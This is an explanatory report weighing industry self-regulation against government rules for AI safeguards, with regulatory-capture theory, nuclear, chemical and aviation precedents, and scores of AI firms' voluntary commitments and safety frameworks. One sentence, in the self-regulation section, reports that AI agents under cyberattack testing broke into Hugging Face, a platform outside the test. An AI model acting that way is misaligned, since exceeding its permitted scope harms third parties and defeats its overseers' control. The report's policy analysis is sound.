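# Company self-regulation or government rules for AI safeguards, and whether safety requirements entrench large firms

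## What is in dispute, and how a safety rule can favour large firms

AI developers use safeguards to keep their systems from causing harm. They train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, monitor customers' use of the models, guard the model files against theft, and limit who may use the strongest versions. In the United States, companies have mostly decided for themselves how much of this to do. People have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether governments should require safeguards, above all for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

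The dispute contains two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether firms or the state should set and enforce safeguards. The second is who loses when someone requires them: which firms pay, which ones close or never start, and which users can no longer get the strongest models. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a government rule may make AI safer and still drive out small developers, and a company that polices itself may cut off more users than a statute would. Someone can also consistently think that firms police themselves badly and that the rule a legislature is likely to pass would be worse.

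US legislators are now considering both questions. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It is unclear how the new majority will respond.

### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

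Under self-regulation, firms set and enforce their own safety rules, individually or through an industry body. They usually do this through voluntary pledges, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026. A company announces what it will do, but no authority can force it to comply.

A disclosure duty legally requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report incidents, but lets the developer decide what the plan contains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put such duties on the largest frontier developers (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Some advocates of light rules would require nothing beyond disclosure. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed federal disclosure duties for developers with large research budgets and a three-year bar on several kinds of state AI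 law, and would otherwise rely on the courts.

An audit adds an outsider who checks whether the developer does what it claims. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. In a pre-release test, someone other than the developer examines the model before customers get it, but if only the test is required, the company still decides whether to release the model. Under licensing, officials must give approval before the product can be sold or before the firm can operate. Safety gating is any arrangement that makes release or access depend on meeting safety requirements, whoever sets them.

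Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, comes last here because the sums can be the largest, but it fits the scale badly. It requires no permission and little paperwork, and it costs a firm nothing directly until something goes wrong and a court traces the harm to the firm. It can also apply in addition to other requirements. Under the federal rules that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November 2026, a company that met every requirement would still be liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

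Self-regulation is often combined with government rules. A public authority may serve as a backstop that can punish firms or take over when they fail to regulate themselves. The standard American example is FINRA, the body through which securities brokers police one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces statutes passed by Congress, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees and approves its work. Several AI executives want a similar body for AI, but without an equivalent agency above it, that body would have much weaker backing than FINRA.

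### The main positions in late 2026

The Trump administration favours self-policing, a position CBS News summarises in the headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. The administration has not been consistent. In June its Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suspend access to its newest models.

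Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, want binding federal rules. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development tied to progress in safety. In June, Amodei had used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules in September. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts his call with open suspicion.

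A third camp puts open access first. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wants to hold developers accountable through product liability and opposes any approval process. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his case. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in many AI startups, similarly argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are built. Sacks is also the adviser in the CBS headline, so this camp overlaps with the administration's. Its distinctive concern is that newcomers would have to wait for approval.

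The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group in Washington, distrusts both the companies and the rules they propose. In *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, the institute's director called for using antimonopoly law to restructure the large technology corporations and regulate their behaviour. When AI executives suggested that competitors might need antitrust relief to discuss slowing down together, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

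### What self-regulation does well, and what it leaves undone

Developers know things that officials do not. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) builds on Friedrich Hayek's argument that good central decisions need knowledge of particular times and places that lawmakers cannot gather. Dickinson thinks this gap is widest in fields that move as fast as AI. Firms can also act faster: a company can tighten a filter the day it finds a hole, whereas American agencies face so many procedural steps in writing a rule that they often avoid revising old ones, which lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would still have judges police firms by applying the existing general law on negligence, fraud and contract.

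Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which reputation also pushes companies to adopt safety practices. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices led them to choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies take an interest in the practice. Sacks expects customers to have a similar effect, because businesses avoid models that behave unpredictably.

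These forces work only on harm that recruits and customers notice and care about, and much of the harm falls on outsiders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on cyberattack tasks when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that was not part of the test. A hypothetical safeguard might cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected damage, of which $2 million would fall on the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses would not buy the safeguard, even though it would prevent far more damage than it costs.

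Competitive pressure is a separate problem because it can discourage safeguards even at a developer that takes other people's losses into account. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. A rival that does not wait gains those weeks. Amodei therefore argues that a single company can endanger the public by retreating from its promises, and that only a law can bind companies that are unwilling to act. Sacks replies that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly at the frontier and themselves say their lead is growing, so they can slow down whenever they like.

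The disagreement is largely about the size of that lead and whether each of the two would trust the other to wait. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece on Sacks's side, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a six-week delay would use up roughly a third of the lead, which is tolerable once but hard to repeat. The estimate supports Sacks less than the piece suggests.

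Hidden information weakens both pledges and light rules more than any other failure does. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the problem as a game between the vendor of an AI system and the business that deploys it. The vendor chooses how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. Outsiders can see how open the system is, but they can punish weak harm reduction only if evidence turns up. Since openness produces evidence, the vendor provides only as much as buyers insist on. Once the deployer has built its work around the system, it cannot easily leave, so evidence of trouble is of little use to it and it monitors the system less. The vendor then spends less on reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor fully meets the visible requirement while the product stays more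 dangerous than it should be.

In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the socially best level of effort would reduce it to zero. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the chance settles at 37%. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27%, and adding an independent audit reduces it to zero. These figures depend on inputs chosen for the example, which generously treats an audit as equivalent to certain detection, so the example is mainly useful for comparing policy instruments. Audit rights and incident reports provide evidence that the vendor does not control, while liability tied to outcomes remains effective even where nobody can inspect the vendor's work.

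### How a rule can favour incumbents

Those failures are an argument for government rules. In AI, the strongest argument against such rules is that they can help incumbents, the firms already established in a market. A safety rule can do this in four ways.

The simplest way a safety rule can favour large firms is through a fixed cost of compliance. If a rule makes every developer spend $2 million a year on auditors, lawyers and paperwork, that is 20% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million and 0.02% for a firm with sales of $10 billion. The table adds a medium-sized firm and a profit margin of 10% before the rule. It also adds a size threshold, which exempts firms with revenue below $500 million. All the numbers are illustrative.

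| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit if all firms comply | Profit if only firms at or above $500 million comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $1 million | loss of $1 million | $1 million |
| $500 million | 0.4% | $50 million | $48 million | $48 million |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion | $998 million | $998 million |

The threshold exempts the small firm from a cost that would wipe it out, while the large firm pays a cost that barely affects it. Much therefore depends on how the rule is drafted. The Townhall piece warns that under an approval process keyed to model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not, but a startup below a threshold of this sort owes nothing. The warning has more force where the threshold is based on training compute alone, since a well-funded newcomer can train a very large model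 before it has any revenue. Another approach is to scale the duty to the company. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would base audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Delay can also favour large firms. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. During a three-month wait for approval, an established developer can keep selling its existing model, while a startup with one product and twelve months of cash uses up a quarter of its money and earns nothing. The effect depends on what has to wait. Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days applies before a developer uses a highly capable model to improve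 future models, so it would not affect a firm with no such model.

The effect of official discretion is harder to quantify. When an official can hold back a product until its maker has met the official's concerns, a firm benefits from knowing the official, employing people who can predict those concerns, and having helped write the standard. Large firms can pay for all of this. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who lack expertise, rely for it on the firms they mean to regulate, and end up with "guardrails that double as moats". Economists call this regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the firms they are meant to restrain. The Townhall piece cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. That is a warning about licences, although the board decided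 who could fly which routes at what fares, not whether aircraft were safe. But discretion does not reliably favour large firms. Sacks himself fears that officials would use model approval to control speech, which would endanger developers of any size, and Anthropic was the company that lost access to its own customers in June 2026.

Lastly, a safety rule can favour some firms by imposing duties that only developers with control over their users can meet. A bill in the House, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a means of shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, cannot recall the copies. For that developer, a duty to monitor or disconnect users may amount to a ban, whatever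 its compliance budget. The effect depends on how a firm distributes its model, so large firms can be disadvantaged too. The Townhall piece names Meta, which releases open models, as the competitor most exposed.

### What a firm's gain from a rule does and does not prove

Economists developed the general theory well before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which Dickinson quotes, George Stigler held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new entrants, and the industry offers votes and money in return. Dickinson adds Mancur Olson's explanation that the public seldom stops this exchange because a few firms each stand to gain a great deal, while millions of consumers each lose too little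 to organise.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own, the rivals sell less or charge more, and the market price rises. The firm gains whenever the price rises by more than the rule adds to its own cost per unit. In the example above, the firm with $10 billion of revenue recovers its $2 million from a price rise of 0.02%, provided that it keeps its sales. The tactic is cheaper and more reliable than selling at a loss to drive competitors out, because it works even if no rival goes bankrupt.

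Bruce Yandle (1983) argued that durable regulation often has two kinds of backer, one providing the public argument and the other money or influence. He called them "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase now used constantly in arguments about AI. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because they closed the legal shops. American meat inspection looks like another example. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and the Treasury continued to pay. Malone News, relying on the economist Patrick Newman, stresses that the 1906 law extended federal compliance requirements to the packers' smaller competitors.

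This history does not prove that such rules are a racket, although Malone News treats it as proof. The packers' profits do not show whether inspection made meat safer. The bootleggers gained, but that could have happened whether the Sunday laws reduced drinking or only moved it to them. A firm can also profit from a safety rule for an innocent reason. If a developer already pays for safeguards and its competitor does not, a rule that binds both removes the developer's disadvantage. We cannot infer Anthropic's motive from its lobbying for binding rules, because it would lobby for them whether Amodei believed every word he writes or wanted to keep competitors out.

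Critics who suspect regulatory capture seldom distinguish between two concerns, that firms may want a rule too heavy for their rivals and that they may want one too light to restrain themselves. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, has bearing on both. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Startups below those levels would have no obligations, so the bill would be an odd way to burden smaller rivals with compliance costs. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complains instead that the bill is too light, because the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion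 in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators. Its text gives more support to the charge that it is too light than to the charge that it is too heavy. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

It is better to judge a rule by whether it reduces harm, and whether another version would reduce harm as much while shutting out fewer firms. A size threshold or public funding for tests may preserve most of the safety benefit and remove most of large firms' advantage. If a company resists such changes without a safety reason, there is some reason to suspect that it supports the rule to limit competition.

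Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, is no better as evidence when taken alone. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares in percent. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. AI would probably score high even without safety rules. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, predict a concentrated market for the underlying models because entrants need assets that incumbents control. They list computing power, the capacity to serve models to users, private training data, the improvement that comes from already having many users, benchmarks, and safety and governance procedures. Because safety procedures are on the list, their effect is hard to separate cleanly from the other causes of concentration. The three expect newcomers mostly to build applications on other firms' models,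 as app developers do on smartphones. The R Street Institute adds that business customers complain of high switching costs.

Capital matters as much. The Townhall piece reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. A challenger that can finance losses on that scale will not fail because of a $2 million audit, though a long delay might still hurt it. The fixed-cost argument applies much better to small developers some way behind the frontier. Sacks himself describes a duopoly that had already formed by September 2026, when no federal law required approval of a model. Showing that a safety rule concentrated a market would require comparing that market with its own earlier trend or with a similar market that had no such rule.

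## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and aircraft

American nuclear operators, chemical makers and Boeing have all policed part of their own safety, but the penalties they faced differed widely. A federal agency could close a nuclear plant whose owner ignored the industry's warnings. The chemical industry's trade association could do little more than expel a member, and in the first ten years of its safety programme it expelled nobody for breaking the rules. Boeing's engineers approved parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf.

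### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months after that advice, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in detail how INPO worked and considered it as a model for oil companies.

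INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers borrowed for that one inspection, none of them from the utility under review. They spent two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks at the site, examining maintenance, training and the operators' performance in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

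INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them how every site had done. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, could also see the grades and charged lower premiums for better-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and the insurer's board would soon have discussed cancelling its cover. By 2011 no utility had tried this.

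The utilities accepted all this because another meltdown anywhere might have ended the business for everyone. Joseph Rees wrote the first in-depth account of the system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He conducted well over a hundred interviews for the book and judged the system a success. But King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that Rees also gave weight to the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", his term for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

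The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much depended on the NRC. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a history of the case, which an executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the agency (Austin 1988). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5, and in late 1986 they rated it 4. Meanwhile, operators slept on shift and played video games in the control room. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to improve the operators' conduct. The engineers reported the problems to the company's management, and when that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency heard about the sleeping operators on 24 March 1987 and ordered a shutdown on 31 March.

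The oil-spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting that order, but according to Pate's own account, the engineers played the decisive part. INPO had been warning the company confidentially for more than two years. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for over a year after receiving one.

INPO had much more influence once the plant was idle. It had convened a panel of industry experts, which criticised the company for not accepting that head office shared the blame. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's directors that senior management had caused the trouble, and asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million.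 That includes its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history, so almost all of the cost came from not being allowed to run the plant.

The oil-spill commission reports that the nuclear industry cut its radiation accident rate to a sixth of its 1980s level and had significantly fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. How much INPO contributed is unknown. Every utility belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also brought more federal rules and stricter enforcement.

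INPO probably did little to burden small utilities or keep out new ones. It charged members by the number of reactors they owned, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors. A newcomer would have had to join to get insurance, but it would have needed a federal licence anyway, and the public reaction to Three Mile Island had already kept the industry from expanding for three decades. Utilities also had little reason to use INPO against each other, since government regulation limited competition between them.

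### Chemicals

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990, and most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted Responsible Care, which Canadian firms had developed, and required every member to take part.

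One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company could meet a requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it.

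King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their emissions, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, so a firm did not score worse merely because it was big or made a dirty product.

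Members were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than firms in the same line of business. They also improved slightly more slowly. Each year the average member gained 0.045 points less than a comparable non-member, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. King and Lenox also compared reductions before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. One possible reason is that the programme turned critics' attention to the firms outside it.

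Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. If there had been no non-members for comparison, the association could have claimed credit for that fall.

King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant, although that test could use data only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

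A harder problem is that firms choose whether to join. If companies that expected trouble cutting pollution joined to get advice, the programme would look less effective than it was. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. In an earlier version of the paper, they use Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may lead Dow to join, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, but that pressure does not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. If plants that enter this way then pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the likely cause.

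They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that a company such as Dow does not apply at one plant what it learned at another. If companies do, the method would make the programme look better at reducing pollution than it was, so this weakness is unlikely to explain the result.

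The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still avert $180 million in losses a year. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain.

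Both findings can be true, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours and appear in a federal database that few people read. If nobody forces it to comply, a company has good reason to follow the advice on accidents and neglect the advice on pollution.

By 2002 the industry was changing the programme. It told critics that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body. If a lack of inspection had been the main weakness, members should then have improved faster than non-members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied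 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

The most likely explanation for the emissions result is that certifiers examined how a company managed its environmental work, not how much it emitted. A plant could be certified without cutting its pollution, which is the proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson's model predicts for AI vendors. The accident result may instead reflect past success, since members that had already prevented many accidents had less room to improve.

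Responsible Care could hardly keep competitors out of the market. In 1996 only about 160 of the 1,500 firms belonged, although they owned roughly a third of the plants, and a small company could avoid the codes by staying out of the association. It might even gain by staying out, because, as Nash observes, firms can get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without joining. The programme could still have burdened small firms indirectly, since members were supposed to audit their suppliers and customers under two of the codes. King and Lenox did not measure the cost of those audits.

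### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but company employees do much of the checking. The FAA has too few specialists to examine everything, so it authorises engineers to approve technical data on its behalf. Some are independent consultants and others work for the manufacturer.

The oil-spill commission praised this arrangement in 2011 as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. It noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Better engines and navigation also contributed to that record, so it does not show that delegation was safe. By 2011 Boeing had obtained a broader authorisation, under which it selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA.

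Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and, in September 2020, published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. In an internal survey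 in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA regulated Boeing and had the legal power to refuse approval of the 737 MAX, but it could not act on a test it did not know about. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, which suggests that better information alone would not have been enough.

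Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and can fine companies that interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

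In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September the agency let Boeing resume part of the final safety check on individual aircraft, which FAA inspectors had taken over for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA now issue the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks.

Delegation probably helps large manufacturers more than small ones. A large company can keep a permanent staff of authorised engineers, while a small one has to hire consultants or wait for the FAA. To show that this kept companies out of the market, someone would have to compare approval times for the two groups. The House committee, which was investigating two crashes, did not do this. Any such advantage is also small compared with the billions of dollars it costs to develop an airliner.

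### The conditions for success

Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline members through outside pressure, evaluate compliance impartially and give members a forum for revising the rules. Impartial evaluation seems to achieve little by itself. Certification left the chemical industry's emissions unchanged, and INPO's inspectors correctly identified the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for two years without getting them fixed.

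The case for sanctions is stronger. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on someone forcing a minority of would-be free riders to comply. A trade association is badly placed to do that. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other, and conclude that "informed outsiders" may have to administer them. The NRC filled that role at Peach Bottom.

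Safety in offshore oil also seems to depend on the regulator. The oil-spill commission found that from 2004 to 2009 the fatality rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. European regulators required each operator to have a complete safety management system. The American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's technical standards and also lobbied for it, had resisted such a requirement for years. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government often adopted those standards as regulations, so its rules had the same weaknesses.

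A regulator therefore needs its own source of knowledge as well as the power to punish. The NRC had its own inspectors and heard directly from the General Electric engineers, while the FAA depended on people Boeing paid for much of what it knew about MCAS.

Shared exposure to an accident helps too, but less than Rees's title suggests. Bhopal damaged the reputation that all chemical companies shared, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing its members' emissions. Nuclear operators had less room to do this, because they could not have explained away another meltdown. Boeing hardly shared its exposure with its rivals. They did not inspect its work, and Airbus could gain customers after a crash that hurt Boeing.

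Like the nuclear utilities, the frontier AI developers are few and have reason to fear a disaster at another company. But their voluntary pledges look more like early Responsible Care, because no authority can enforce them. The developers also compete fiercely, which makes INPO's methods riskier to copy. If established AI companies graded a newcomer's safety and controlled the insurance it needed, they would have the means and the motive to keep it out. A public agency could reduce that danger by hearing appeals against the grades and making sure a newcomer could buy insurance elsewhere.

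## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and let outsiders do the same, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, report on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

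The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues later tried to check all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

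Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and 11 companies had published nothing that earned credit for protecting model weights.

A company that protected its model weights well without publicly disclosing its measures would have scored zero on the commitment to secure them. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and some security measures are better kept secret. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

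It is also unclear whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, raised the same problem of self-selection. King and Lenox could compare its members with chemical firms outside the programme, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories.

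### How a company safety framework works

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish rules for when they would hold a model back. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published such rules when that paper appeared.

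Companies call these rules safety frameworks. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, a test for it, the safeguards required if a model reaches it, and a decision to be made. Suppose the threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Before release, the company might set planning tasks for volunteers and let half of them use the model. Testers also have to push the model hard, because a model that refuses or misunderstands a question can look less capable than it is. If the model reaches the threshold, the framework requires safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and stronger protection for the weights. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to release the model, delay it or stop work on it.

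The wording of the threshold affects how much discretion the company's managers have. If 10% of the volunteers succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the model has clearly crossed a threshold set at a gain of 10 percentage points. But if the framework refers only to "substantial" help, managers can decide what that means after they have seen the result, with a launch date approaching.

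The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds. It also found problems with how companies make the final decision about release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

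*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better now, though low scores are unsurprising in a field this young.

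For the institute's index, which covers more than frameworks, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the companies' overall grades, where an A is worth 4.0, beside the scores for the 2023 commitments.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Overall grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
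| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google (in 2026, Google DeepMind) | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | did not sign | F (0.33) |

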